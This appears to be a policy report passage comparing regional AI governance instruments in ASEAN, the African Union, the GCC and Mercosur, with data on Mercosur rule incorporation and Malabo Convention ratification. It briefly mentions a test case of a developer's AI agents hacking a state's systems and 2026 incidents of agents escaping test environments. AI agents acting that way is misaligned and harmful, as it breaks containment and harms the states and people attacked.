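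The ASEAN AI Safety Network will share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary from a project that tracks digital policy for civil society groups. The network will also support two existing bodies, the meeting of senior digital officials and the Working Group on AI Governance. Of the risks named in the declaration, the summary highlights misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity among members. Both the summary and Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describe the network as voluntary and non-binding.

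The declaration left ministers to define how the network would operate and to find lasting funding for it. Malaysia, which had proposed the network, was to present a formal plan.

Progress since then has been slower than ASEAN expected. In August 2025, *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (The Sun, 2025) reported that an initial rollout would come by early 2026. In January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). The network still did not formally exist on 18 July, when Kao told an audience in Shanghai that it "will be formally established within this year" (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026). It is unclear whether this has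 happened.

In the test case, a developer's AI agents have broken into a state's systems. Even at full strength, the network could give that state only a little help. It could lend experts and share what other members had learned about the model, but it could not demand the developer's logs, and neither the developer nor the host state would have to answer its letters. The network scores low on all of Abbott's measures.

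Most ASEAN members lack AI safety expertise, and a network that pooled it would do some of the groundwork for a regulator. Singapore already has an AI safety institute, which helped found the international network of these institutes in 2024. If AI SAFE gave Singapore's neighbours regular access to people who can test models, a later treaty could add the legal powers. That depends on staff and money, and ASEAN had settled neither when it adopted the declaration.

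### The legal framework that the Philippines promised

ASEAN's chair rotates every year, and each chair brings its own projects. In January 2024, Martin Romualdez, the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said at Davos that the Philippines would propose a legal framework for AI in Southeast Asia when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. A binding regional AI law would have been a sharp change for ASEAN, which was about to publish a voluntary guide.

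By December 2025 the idea had faded. RSIS's *Regional and Domestic Interests in the Philippines’ ASEAN Agenda* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, gave good reasons to expect something smaller. The talks on the digital economy agreement had shown that such a legal text can take years, but an ASEAN chair serves for only one year. The Philippines also had less developed AI rules at home than some of its neighbours, which made it a less convincing sponsor. RSIS thought ethical frameworks for sectors such as healthcare and finance were more likely, because they would not require another binding digital agreement.

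The Philippines' year as ASEAN chair turned out to be mostly about trade. Kao described plans for leaders to adopt a declaration at the November summit on helping small businesses grow with AI. The year's binding text was the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. presented it in October as a guide for the region on AI, according to CNA's *Landmark ASEAN digital pact will guide region on AI, digital economy* (2026).

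Singapore takes over as ASEAN chair in 2027 and will try to align members' approaches to AI governance, according to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026). It has more technical capacity than the Philippines and a clearer interest in safety. In September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the United Nations for common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution to manage AI risks (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). Singapore, the ASEAN member best placed to lead on frontier AI, may therefore prefer to seek binding rules at the global level rather than through ASEAN. It could pursue both, but a small foreign ministry can pursue only a limited number of negotiations at once.

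### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is a trade agreement that also covers AI. Negotiations began in September 2023 and took 14 rounds to reach "substantial conclusion" in October 2025, according to *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025), a note from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. Officials settled the last points in Manila in late May 2026. According to ASEAN's closing statement (2026), the agreement covers online trade and payments, digital identity, data protection, cybersecurity, competition, the movement of digital workers, and "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence".

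Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, calls DEFA the bloc's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, so the agreement as a whole scores high on obligation. The part on AI probably requires much less. Kao described it in Shanghai as "cooperation in emerging technologies, with particular focus on AI" that would prepare for regulatory frameworks, which suggests that the regulation itself is still to come. Nuval (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, summarises it as using AI to promote innovation and prepare economies for its effects. A government could hardly break a duty to cooperate on AI unless it refused to take part.

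#### When it takes effect

DEFA enters into force 180 days after signing and replaces ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce, according to a Singapore government release reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). Counted from 14 November, the 180 days end on 13 May 2027. The ASEAN Secretariat expects DEFA to enter into force in early 2027, according to *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (Xinhua, 2026). Either date would be earlier than JETRO's forecast of 12 to 18 months.

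Despite the fixed date, members still have to complete their own national procedures. Before the signing, a Philippine official told BusinessWorld that the agreement would go through domestic approval in the ASEAN countries, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. How the treaty applies to a member that has not finished by May is unclear. The 2019 agreement gives some reason for caution, since members signed it in January of that year and it took effect only in December 2021.

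#### Members that go first

Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, acknowledged after the signing that members differ widely in infrastructure, regulation and business readiness. DEFA therefore lets countries that are ready start on an initiative and lets the rest join later, which ASEAN's charter already permits for economic commitments. Gan gave the example of countries that agree to let data cross their borders in certain sectors, subject to safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security.

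Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* adds that DEFA can grow through later protocols and implementing arrangements. This may be the agreement's most useful feature for frontier AI, because a few members with capable regulators could, in principle, agree on incident reports or model tests under it without waiting for all eleven. Nobody has proposed such a protocol, and Gan expects the first projects to be digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

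Before DEFA was signed, the foundation forecast that it would handle disputes more through training, phased implementation and coordination between regulators than through formal settlement. If that is right, the agreement also scores low on delegation.

#### The unpublished text

Civil society groups long complained that they could not see what their governments were negotiating. In a joint letter delivered on 23 October, while talks were still under way, digital rights groups, labour organisations and consumer advocates objected to the lack of public consultation and access to drafts, according to Consumers' Association of Penang's *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement*. In September 2026, groups again asked for consultation and access to drafts, along with stronger protection of privacy, workers and governments' freedom to regulate, Liang (2026) reported in *Civil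 society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact*.

The day after the signing, the Philippine union federation Sentro called it "a serious failure of democratic accountability" and demanded that the government publish the agreement and submit it to the Senate. Damicog (2026), in *Labor Groups Demand Transparency in ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, also quotes the riders' group KAGULONG, which insisted that DEFA must not stop governments from regulating digital platforms in the public interest.

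Their concern is mainly with gig work, but it also applies directly to frontier AI. Many digital trade agreements forbid governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over source code as a condition of selling their software. In the EU, the Commission's power to test a model includes access to source code. If DEFA has such a clause, an ASEAN regulator would need an exception wide enough for safety testing. Outsiders cannot tell whether DEFA has one until they can read the text. A trade treaty could therefore make frontier AI rules harder to enforce, even if its article on AI is harmless.

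### The African Union's strategy and trade protocol

The African Union has also paired a voluntary AI document with a binding trade text. Its Executive Council endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. The strategy is mainly a development plan, covering skills, data, computing infrastructure, investment and the use of AI in fields such as farming and health. It asks member states to write national strategies and set up governance bodies in a first phase that began in 2025.

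The AU strategy takes risk seriously, but it focuses mostly on bias against African people, lost jobs, disinformation and harm to the continent's languages and cultures. These are reasonable priorities for countries that buy AI systems trained elsewhere on other people's data, but they lead to different rules from those a regulator would write to prevent a catastrophic accident. On Abbott's measures, the strategy imposes no legal obligation on members, its timetable gives it a little precision, and it delegates coordination but not enforcement to AU bodies.

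The Protocol on Digital Trade is a stronger instrument. It is part of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), the AU's project for a single African market. The AU Assembly adopted it in February 2024. Its article on emerging technologies commits parties to facilitate the adoption and regulation of these technologies and to try to develop frameworks for their safe and ethical use, with further detail in an annex. The protocol comes under the AfCFTA's dispute system, which lets one state bring a case against another before a panel. No other AI instrument of the four blocs is known to delegate as much authority.

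The effect on frontier developers is still small. A state that only has to "try" to develop a framework will rarely lose a case about it, and a panel would rule on the conduct of governments, not companies. The protocol also binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can be slow. The AU's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection took nine years to gather enough ratifications to enter into force.

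The protocol limits when a member state can demand the source code of software owned by people and firms from other member states. It allows disclosure for legitimate public policy reasons, and an annex covers the criteria for judging those reasons. The limit might not protect an American developer without an African subsidiary. If African states ever want to test frontier models, the annex would be a good place to add safety testing as a legitimate reason for disclosure.

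### The Gulf's manual

The GCC has adopted only guidance so far. Its Secretary-General, Jasem Albudaiwi, told a forum of legislators in Abu Dhabi on 7 October 2025 that the "absence of unified legislative standards" was among the main remaining challenges, along with data protection and the use of AI for harmful activities or cyberattacks (GCC, 2025). He also listed what the bloc had produced since it formed a team on AI and emerging technologies in June 2021. The main item is a Guiding Manual for the Ethics of AI Use, and the others are frameworks on AI in public services and on predicting climate events and managing disasters. Officials were also preparing a "unified Gulf guiding strategy" for AI, which, judging by its title, would be guidance rather than law.

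According to GulfBase (2025), the manual's principles include preserving human autonomy, making systems safe and reliable, promoting justice and non-discrimination, and protecting privacy and data security. Under the manual, AI should also respect human dignity, Islamic principles and the national identity of GCC states. The phrase "safe and reliable" could cover almost everything in a frontier developer's safety framework, but it gives a regulator nothing to measure.

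In July 2025, Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority adopted the manual and launched a national AI policy under which users of AI should comply with the manual as well as the country's data protection law. This gave a voluntary regional document some standing in a member state without a treaty or ratification.

But the policy is mainly about how Bahrain's government uses AI. It is written for officials, legislators, researchers and people who use digital public services. It can influence what a ministry buys, and a large public customer has some bargaining power over its suppliers. It does not reach a developer that sells to private firms in Bahrain, let alone one that only trains models in a Gulf data centre. That last gap will matter more each year, because Gulf states have invested tens of billions of dollars in AI, by Albudaiwi's figures, and plan to invest far more.

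### Mercosur's declaration

Mercosur has agreed the least on AI. Its main text is a 2023 declaration of principles on human rights and AI, issued by the bloc's meeting of senior human rights officials. That meeting is not one of the three organs that can bind members, so members don't have to write the declaration into national law. The declaration is also worded generally and sets up no body to apply it.

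Mercosur does not appear close to adopting a regional AI act. Its parliament can recommend one, but only the bloc's three decision-making organs could make it binding. Brazil, by far the bloc's largest market, has worked on its own AI law and may see little reason to wait for its neighbours.

### The instruments compared

The table grades each instrument by what states are expected to do about AI under it. The grades for DEFA are based on official descriptions and forecasts.

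| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide (2024) | None | Moderate for company procedures | None |
| ASEAN expanded guide (2025) | None | Low to moderate | None |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network declaration (2025) | None; voluntary | Low | Low; a secretariat without powers |
| ASEAN DEFA (2026) | Binding treaty, but probably only cooperation on AI | Probably low on AI | Probably low |
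| AU Continental AI Strategy (2024) | None | Low | Low; coordination only |
| AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol (2024) | Binding on states that ratify, but weak on AI | Low on AI | Moderate; disputes between states |
| GCC Guiding Manual | None, unless a member adopts it | Low | None |
| Mercosur declaration (2023) | None | Low | None |

None of these instruments is known to single out frontier models, set a compute threshold or define a catastrophic risk. The closest are the ASEAN expanded guide, which makes recommendations on incident reporting and outside testing, and the remark about cyberattacks in Albudaiwi's speech. Kao went further in Shanghai and claimed a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans", but no ASEAN text makes this a rule.

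The omission is understandable because most of these texts date from 2023 to 2025, when the visible harms were deepfakes, scams and biased decisions. Frontier developers were also all abroad, and a government might well have expected California or Brussels to regulate them. The hacks of 2026 weaken that reasoning, because AI agents that escape a test environment can attack a computer in any country.

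### Whether documents change conduct

Some researchers are more optimistic about this record. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge uses 327 policy documents to support a hopeful view of AI governance, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published an argument that regional rules on AI can last.

There is a decent case for optimism. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that states often choose soft law for sensible reasons. Soft law, meaning commitments that are weak on obligation, precision or delegation, is quicker to agree, requires governments to give up less sovereignty, and lets them learn before they commit themselves. ASEAN's record fits this argument well. Within three years it went from a voluntary guide to an expanded version, then to a planned safety network and a binding treaty that at least mentions AI. Bahrain's adoption of the Gulf manual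 shows that a voluntary regional text can enter national policy.

Policy documents, however many there are, are evidence of what governments write. They can show that members use the same principles and definitions, which makes a later common law easier to draft, but they are not evidence that a regulator has asked a company for anything or that a company has tested a model differently as a result. Governments may even sign voluntary texts readily because they expect no consequences, in which case a growing number of these texts would be little evidence of their willingness to accept a rule with penalties.

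Similar wording does not prove that the bloc caused it, either. ASEAN's guide borrows heavily from a framework that Singapore had already published, and governments around the world have drawn on the same OECD and UNESCO principles, so two neighbours with matching AI policies may both have copied a third party. To credit the bloc, a researcher would need to find a member that changed course after the regional text appeared and probably would not have done so otherwise. Bahrain is a possible example, but it launched its national policy and adopted the manual at the same time, so it is hard to tell which led to the other.

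Better evidence would be a developer that filed an incident report because of a regional rule, or changed a safeguard after a regional body tested its model. There is no known case of either in any of the four blocs. The claim that regional rules can be enforced may still prove correct, since the oldest of these instruments is only three years old and the most important is not yet in force. For now, the blocs' much longer record in other fields is a better guide to whether it will.

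Binding AI law is coming from individual member states. Vietnam passed a national AI law in December 2025. A year earlier, Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill that includes duties for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk. Laws like these could give a bloc binding rules to harmonise, rather than only principles, or they could diverge before it tries.

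## The gap between signing a rule and having it in law

If a bloc did adopt a binding AI rule, its members would still have to put it into their own law. Researchers use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the rules a bloc adopts and those that are in force and applied in its members. By 2008, Mercosur's four members had incorporated only about two thirds of their common rules. Most of Africa's largest states are still not parties to the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection, which entered into force in 2023.

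### Mercosur's last-member rule

Under Mercosur's principle of simultaneous entry into force, a rule enters into force only once every member has incorporated it into domestic law. This in effect gives each government two vetoes. A government can block a decision during negotiations, even just by being absent, or it can agree to the decision and then never incorporate it.

The second veto is very easy to use, according to Ventura, in *Asimetrías cruzadas o cubismo normativo*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank. A state can leave a rule unincorporated, or incorporate it and hold back the notice to the secretariat, which lets it choose the starting date. Ventura, a law professor who also advised the secretariat, found that a state could do this systematically without any penalty. (The founders suspended Venezuela some years later, partly over rules it had not incorporated.)

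Simultaneous entry into force protects members from the disadvantage of going first. If three members raise a tariff and the fourth does not, imports will come in through the fourth. A common rule on AI could have the same problem, because a state that introduced strict testing duties first might lose data-centre investment to a neighbour that had not yet adopted them.

In practice, though, Ventura reports that no country waits for the secretariat's announcement, and that each applies a rule as soon as its own law contains it. Argentina relied on this practice in a dispute with Brazil over textiles, and the arbitrators accepted the argument. Many agreements between ministers also set their own conditions for taking effect. A 1996 protocol on cooperation in criminal cases, for example, takes effect between the first two states to ratify it. As a result, a rule may be law in two or three countries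 while officially in force in none, a situation Ventura calls a cubist mosaic. A developer selling a model across the region would have to check each country separately, which harmonisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How much reached national law

*Empty Promises and Non-Incorporation in Mercosur* (Arnold 2016) gives the fullest count, covering all 1,033 policies that Mercosur adopted between 1994 and 2008 and that needed incorporation. The secretariat released this information only one rule at a time, so Arnold pieced the record together from three overlapping extracts of its database. Because some policies concerned only some of the members, the total was 3,560 cases, where each case is one policy in one country.

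| Member | Share incorporated by 2008 | Median delay where the state incorporated the rule | Median wait so far where it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Between Uruguay and Brazil | 389 days | 1,851 days |
| Brazil | 75.7% | 207 days | 1,813 days |
| Paraguay | Between Uruguay and Brazil | 439 days | 1,446 days |
| Uruguay | 63.0% | 348 days | 1,820 days |

The delays in the third column cover only the rules that made it into law. Those delays are reasonable, since many national legislatures take a year over an ordinary bill. The rules in the last column had typically been waiting for four or five years when the count ended, and a few had waited for more than ten.

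Arnold cites a 2014 study of regional trade agreements by the political scientist Julia Gray as evidence that Mercosur's level of non-incorporation is about average. The shares had also risen since a low point in 1996. Arnold's figures are now old, and an equally complete count for later years is hard to find. Andrade (2012), in *O retrato da integração pela via normativa no Mercosul*, checked official gazettes for decisions from 2008 to 2010 and also concluded that members had failed to incorporate a large part of the bloc's rules.

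Official figures also need careful reading. By Ventura's unofficial count, every state that had to act had done so for 517 of the 1,060 rules that needed incorporation by 2004, or 49%. Mercosur's members then decided on a new method, which counted rules "in force" and included those that never needed incorporation and those since repealed. Under that method, the figure for the same record was 65%.

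#### Four states at once

The national shares overstate how much common law Mercosur had, because a rule that needs all four members is only as far along as the slowest. Suppose that every rule needed all four, and that Argentina and Paraguay each incorporated 70%, a round figure between Uruguay's 63% and Brazil's 75.7%. At most 63% of the rules could then be in force everywhere, and only if the other three had incorporated every rule that Uruguay had. If instead each state's choices had nothing to do with the others', the share would be

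0.63 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.757 ≈ 0.23,

or about 23%.

These figures only illustrate the problem. Not every rule needs all four members, or Arnold would have had 4,132 cases instead of 3,560. The members' choices are also related, because a rule that is awkward for one government is often awkward for its neighbours.

Ventura's data show that each of the four Mercosur states had incorporated between 71% and 79% of the resolutions the Common Market Group had passed by 2004, but only 49% were in force in all four. If the states had chosen independently, that figure would have been about 30%. They therefore tended to pass over the same rules, but they differed enough to leave the common figure more than twenty percentage points below the lowest national one. Hardly any rule was missing from all four countries, and most of those not yet in force everywhere were already law in two or three.

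This result is discouraging for frontier AI rules because a region can have a poor record even when its governments are fairly diligent. The problem gets worse as membership grows. If each of ASEAN's eleven states incorporated 90% of common rules, independently of the others, only about 31% would be law in all eleven.

### What makes some rules slower

Arnold also tried to explain the delays with a survival model, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here, it is used to study how long rules wait to be incorporated. The method can include unfinished cases. A rule that had been waiting for ten years in 2008 counts as taking at least ten years, whereas an average of completed cases would leave it out.

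The model uses the logarithm of time, so a coefficient of 1.46 multiplies the expected delay by e^1.46, or about 4.3. The table converts the main coefficients the same way.

| Feature of the case | Coefficient | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Technical regulation, compared with a common tariff rule | 1.46 | About 4.3 times as long |
| Deeper cooperation between governments, compared with a common tariff rule | 1.20 | About 3.3 times as long |
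| Rule that changes an earlier Mercosur rule | 0.26 | About 30% longer |
| Rule with a technical annex | −0.15 | About 14% shorter |
| State chaired Mercosur when it adopted the rule | −0.19 | About 17% shorter |
| Brazil, compared with Uruguay | −0.65 | About 48% shorter |

The first row, technical regulations, is the most relevant to AI, because a common rule on testing models would resemble a technical regulation far more than a tariff. Technical regulations made up 1,537 of the 3,560 cases. They were among the slowest Mercosur rules to become law, even though few voters care about technical matters and some technical standards have spread well through other blocs. Tariff rules were among the fastest, as were exceptions to the common tariff, which governments wanted in order to help particular domestic industries.

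Arnold treats a technical annex, which sets out the details of a rule, as a sign that the delegates had prepared properly. Having an annex shortened delays only slightly. Delays tended to be longer when more political actors could block a measure at home and when the text was more complex, but Arnold could not rule out chance for either result.

#### Promises that governments did not mean to keep

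Arnold mainly argues that governments sometimes adopt a rule for the credit, expecting never to carry it out. This makes sense if signing brings a benefit, applying the rule would be burdensome, and nobody will notice or punish them if they don't apply it. Mercosur clearly met the last condition, since its incorporation records were not public.

One of Arnold's two tests of the idea looked at conflict between members. Brazil and Argentina had economic crises around 2000, and between 1999 and 2002 the members fought over trade in chicken, car tyres and sugar. At the same time, they announced a "relaunch" of Mercosur, with new institutions and closer cooperation, to reassure investors and foreign partners, but little came of it. In the model, policies on deeper cooperation took an average of 2,454 days longer to incorporate if governments had adopted them in a year of severe conflict rather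 than a calm one. Conflict made no clear difference to other kinds of policy.

The other test was whether public support for regional cooperation affected how long policies took to become law. Ministers sit on Mercosur's Common Market Council, while officials staff the two lower bodies, and only the ministers have to impress voters. When public support rose from 70.4% to 89.8%, policies on deeper cooperation that ministers had adopted took an average of 2,893 days (nearly eight years) longer to become law. Public opinion made almost no difference for similar policies that officials had adopted.

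Empty promises explain this strange result well. The sizes of the two effects deserve some caution because both compare conditions near the extremes of the data. The data also violated one of the model's statistical assumptions, though Arnold got similar results from methods that do not need it. And no model can measure what a minister intended. The Council had the worst record of the three bodies, with 39% of its decisions fully incorporated, and Ventura offers a more innocent explanation. Many Council decisions came from meetings of justice and interior ministers and needed the approval of national parliaments. That would explain why Council decisions were slow in general, but not why they became slower as Mercosur became more popular.

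Arnold found no sign that members delayed in order to profit from their neighbours' compliance. A state gains most by undercutting a common tariff, so such delay should have slowed tariff rules, but members incorporated them quickly. Arnold attributes this to simultaneous entry into force, under which a rule takes effect in every member at the same time. If Ventura is right that states apply rules as soon as they incorporate them, this arrangement protected members less than it appeared to on paper, and a bloc should not count on it where data centres are at stake.

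### The Malabo Convention

Officials drafted the African Union's Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in 2011, and the Union's Assembly adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. Of the four blocs' treaties, it is probably the closest in subject to frontier AI rules. It needed 15 ratifications, and Mauritania deposited the fifteenth in May 2023. The convention entered into force on 8 June 2023, as EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* reports.

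Unlike Mercosur, the African Union chose to bring its treaty into force after a fixed number of ratifications. Under this rule, no single state can hold up the others, but the most important ones can stay outside. Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia had not ratified the treaty when it entered into force. Treaty-makers can avoid this by also requiring ratification from states that make up a large share of the regulated activity. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which Arnold mentions for comparison, needed 55 states that together produced at least 55% of the relevant carbon dioxide emissions. An AI treaty could similarly wait for members with most of a region's data-centre capacity, although those members could then block it.

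#### How many states have joined

The African Union's status list of 8 July 2024 records 16 ratifications and 21 signatures among 55 members (African Union, 2024). The two are only loosely connected. Of the 21 states that had signed, eight had ratified and 13 had not, including Benin, which signed in January 2015. Another eight states had joined without signing first, and the remaining 26 had done neither.

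The number of ratifications has probably risen since. The London think tank Chatham House still gave 16 in October 2025, in *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and Lesotho have ratified, which would make 19. The campaign group Youth Democracy Cohort gives 20 on its page *The Malabo Convention* (2026) but doesn't name the countries. Kenya had not ratified by September 2026, when campaigners there were still urging it to, according to Naliaka's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (2026).

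It is odd that such a simple number is uncertain. The African Union's index, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, appears to give no date of entry into force for the convention, three years after it took effect. A company that wanted to know where the treaty applied would have to consult other sources.

#### Why it stalled

Much of the trouble came from the treaty's text, which combines electronic transactions, personal data protection and cybersecurity, while African governments have generally passed separate laws on these subjects. Governments also differ in how they define cybercrime and in their standards for evidence and for intercepting communications. A state that liked the data protection chapter had to accept the other two as well, and perhaps rewrite laws it had only just passed.

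Limited participation in the drafting did not help. EU Cyber Direct notes that not all members took part, and that the African Union Commission held only three workshops to validate the draft, with little involvement from companies or civil society. The text had also aged by the time the convention took effect. A month later, a Carnegie Endowment panel (2023) considered, among other questions, whether a document from 2011 was still fit for purpose.

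African governments were willing to negotiate and sign cyber treaties. Algeria chaired the negotiations for the United Nations convention on cybercrime, and 21 African states signed it within a week of its opening in October 2025, as many as had signed the Malabo Convention in ten years. But signing is easier than ratifying, and those states may be just as slow to ratify the new treaty.

#### National laws without the treaty

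Data protection law spread across Africa anyway. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a survey by the research centre CIPIT at Strathmore University in Kenya, counts 44 countries with such a law and 37 with a working authority. The 44 countries are more than twice the number that have ratified the convention.

Some of the most active regulators are in countries that have not ratified the treaty. Kenya's data protection authority made over 110 decisions in 2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026), and Nigeria's authority began an enforcement drive against universities and colleges. Namibia and Mozambique, which both ratified in 2019, were still working on their first data protection laws in early 2026.

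In this field, then, ratification was neither necessary nor sufficient for a national law, though the convention may have helped as a model to copy from. A government that wants to regulate AI companies can evidently do so without waiting for a continental treaty, and one that has joined such a treaty may still have no law or regulator. States that act separately lose the common standard and a settled way to get evidence from one another. In the test case of an AI attack across a border, the injured state would badly need that evidence.

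### Three explanations and their remedies

The Mercosur and Malabo records support three explanations of the gap, each of which calls for a different remedy. Governments may never have intended to keep the promise, they may have intended to but mishandled the paperwork, or they may lack the people and money to put the rule into practice.

| Explanation | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it | Remedy |
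|---|---|---|---|
| Empty promises | Arnold's results on conflict and popularity; 13 states that signed the Malabo Convention without ratifying it | 26 African states did not even sign; routine technical rules were slow too | Publish each state's record; set deadlines; attach a cost to delay |
| Poor administration | Ministries unaware of their duties; faster incorporation of well-prepared rules | A technical annex saves only about 14% of the time | Check drafts against national law before adoption; make one office responsible |
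| Lack of capacity | Ratifiers without a data protection law; slow cross-border investigations | Kenya and Nigeria regulate actively but have not ratified | Train staff; share experts; supply model laws |

Administrative failure is the least dramatic of the three and probably the most underrated. Ventura describes governments in which part of a ministry did not know it was supposed to incorporate a rule, or departments disagreed about who should do it and by what kind of legal act. Foreign ministries had to coordinate everything with small staffs. The rules left unincorporated included some on Mercosur's own symbols, such as its flag, which it is unlikely any government was secretly resisting. About 92% of the bloc's rules needed only an act of the executive, so parliaments were not usually the obstacle.

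Mercosur tried to fix this. Under a 2002 decision, each member state must consult the responsible national bodies before the bloc adopts a rule. The consultation normally takes no more than 60 days, and the state must say in writing whether incorporation will need parliament or only the executive. From late 2003 the decision-making bodies sent back many drafts that had not gone through this process. Ventura expected the process to produce fewer but better rules, and warned that a favourable answer in the consultation did not guarantee incorporation.

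The argument that countries lack capacity rather than law is strongest for cybercrime. In allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that Africa has enough legal frameworks but too few institutions that can work together under pressure. A single fraud may leave evidence with a bank, a phone company and a cryptocurrency exchange in different countries, and the money moves while officials work out whom to ask. The article cites Operation Serengeti 2.0 as a case where cooperation worked. In the summer of 2025, police from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. It proposes regular continental exercises in which police, regulators, banks and telecoms companies practise responding to an attack.

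The operation shows that trained people with established contacts can achieve a lot without universal ratification. But it targeted criminals whom every participating government wanted to catch, whereas some governments may be hoping for a frontier developer's investment.

These explanations mostly concern different stages. Insincerity and bad paperwork stop a rule from becoming national law, while lack of capacity does more harm afterwards, when the state has to apply it. Kenya could surely ratify the Malabo Convention if it wanted to. Namibia ratified it and then had to build a data protection system almost from nothing.

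A common rule on frontier AI would be exposed to all three problems. A minister gets good publicity from a declaration on AI safety at a summit, and the drawbacks come later, when a developer threatens to build its data centre elsewhere. Responsibility could fall to the ministry for technology, trade, the interior or defence, or to none of them. Few members have anyone who can test a model. The bloc would also struggle to tell which problem it had, because an insincere government can always claim it lacks staff. It could find out by asking each member, before the rule is adopted, to name the legal act it will use, the authority that will apply the rule and the budget for it. A government that wants to comply but lacks the means can at least describe what it needs.

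### Legal delay and the pace of AI

Delay matters more for AI rules than for chicken tariffs because AI can change substantially before a rule becomes law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 110 days. At that rate, they would double roughly two to four times during Mercosur's median delays of 207 to 439 days. Models would then be handling tasks about four to sixteen times as long by the time a typical member had incorporated the rule.

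If Mercosur had adopted an AI rule in March 2025, when the longest time horizon was about an hour, Paraguay, at its median pace, would have incorporated it around the end of May 2026. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. Officials would be starting to apply the rule, written for assistants that help with short jobs, to agents that can work through several days' worth of a professional's tasks.

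The comparison is rough. The medians cover only the rules that states did incorporate, count each state separately, and leave out the negotiation beforehand, so the real delay for a bloc would usually be longer. But a model does not become twice as dangerous when its time horizon doubles. It also makes little sense to project such a trend over the life of a treaty, since the Malabo Convention's nine years would come to about thirty doublings.

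Some rules would still work despite the delay between signing and becoming law. A duty to report serious incidents within 15 days, or to protect model weights from theft, means much the same thing whether models can work on a task for an hour or a week. Rules that contain a technical measurement become outdated much faster.

#### A threshold that stays still

The compute threshold is the clearest example. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that some of them advanced the frontier. A treaty that copied California's number would not have covered those models.

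Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator relying on such estimates could have assumed that a model was above the line when the company knew it was below. The regulator might not have noticed the mistake, because a company below the line has no duty to send the reports that would reveal it.

This happens because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed falls to a third of its previous level every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations on the day a bloc adopts its rule could then be matched with about 2.7 × 10²⁵ after 439 days, and with about 5 × 10²¹ after nine years. At that rate, the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would last only about two years longer, and it would bring more models under the rule in the meantime.

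### Annexes that change without a new treaty

Environmental and shipping treaties have long addressed this problem, usually by putting the lasting obligations in the main text and the technical details in an annex, which the parties can change without ratifying anything again.

CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, lists protected species in appendices. Its parties can change the two main lists by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect 90 days after the meeting, except for states that enter a reservation. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the timetable for phasing out a listed chemical by a qualified majority if they fail to reach consensus. The new timetable binds every party, normally six months after formal notice. MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, uses tacit acceptance, which means that an amendment to an annex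 is accepted unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object within a set period of at least ten months. The amendment takes effect six months after it is accepted.

| Procedure | What can stop a change | Time from decision to effect | Doublings at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITES appendices | Failure to win two thirds of the vote | 90 days | About 0.8 |
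| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Failure to win a qualified majority | About 6 months | About 1.7 |
| MARPOL tacit acceptance | Objections by a third of parties or half of tonnage | At least 16 months | At least 4.4 |
| Mercosur incorporation | Inaction by any one member | Medians of 207 to 439 days per state, plus the wait for the last | About 2 to 4, often more |

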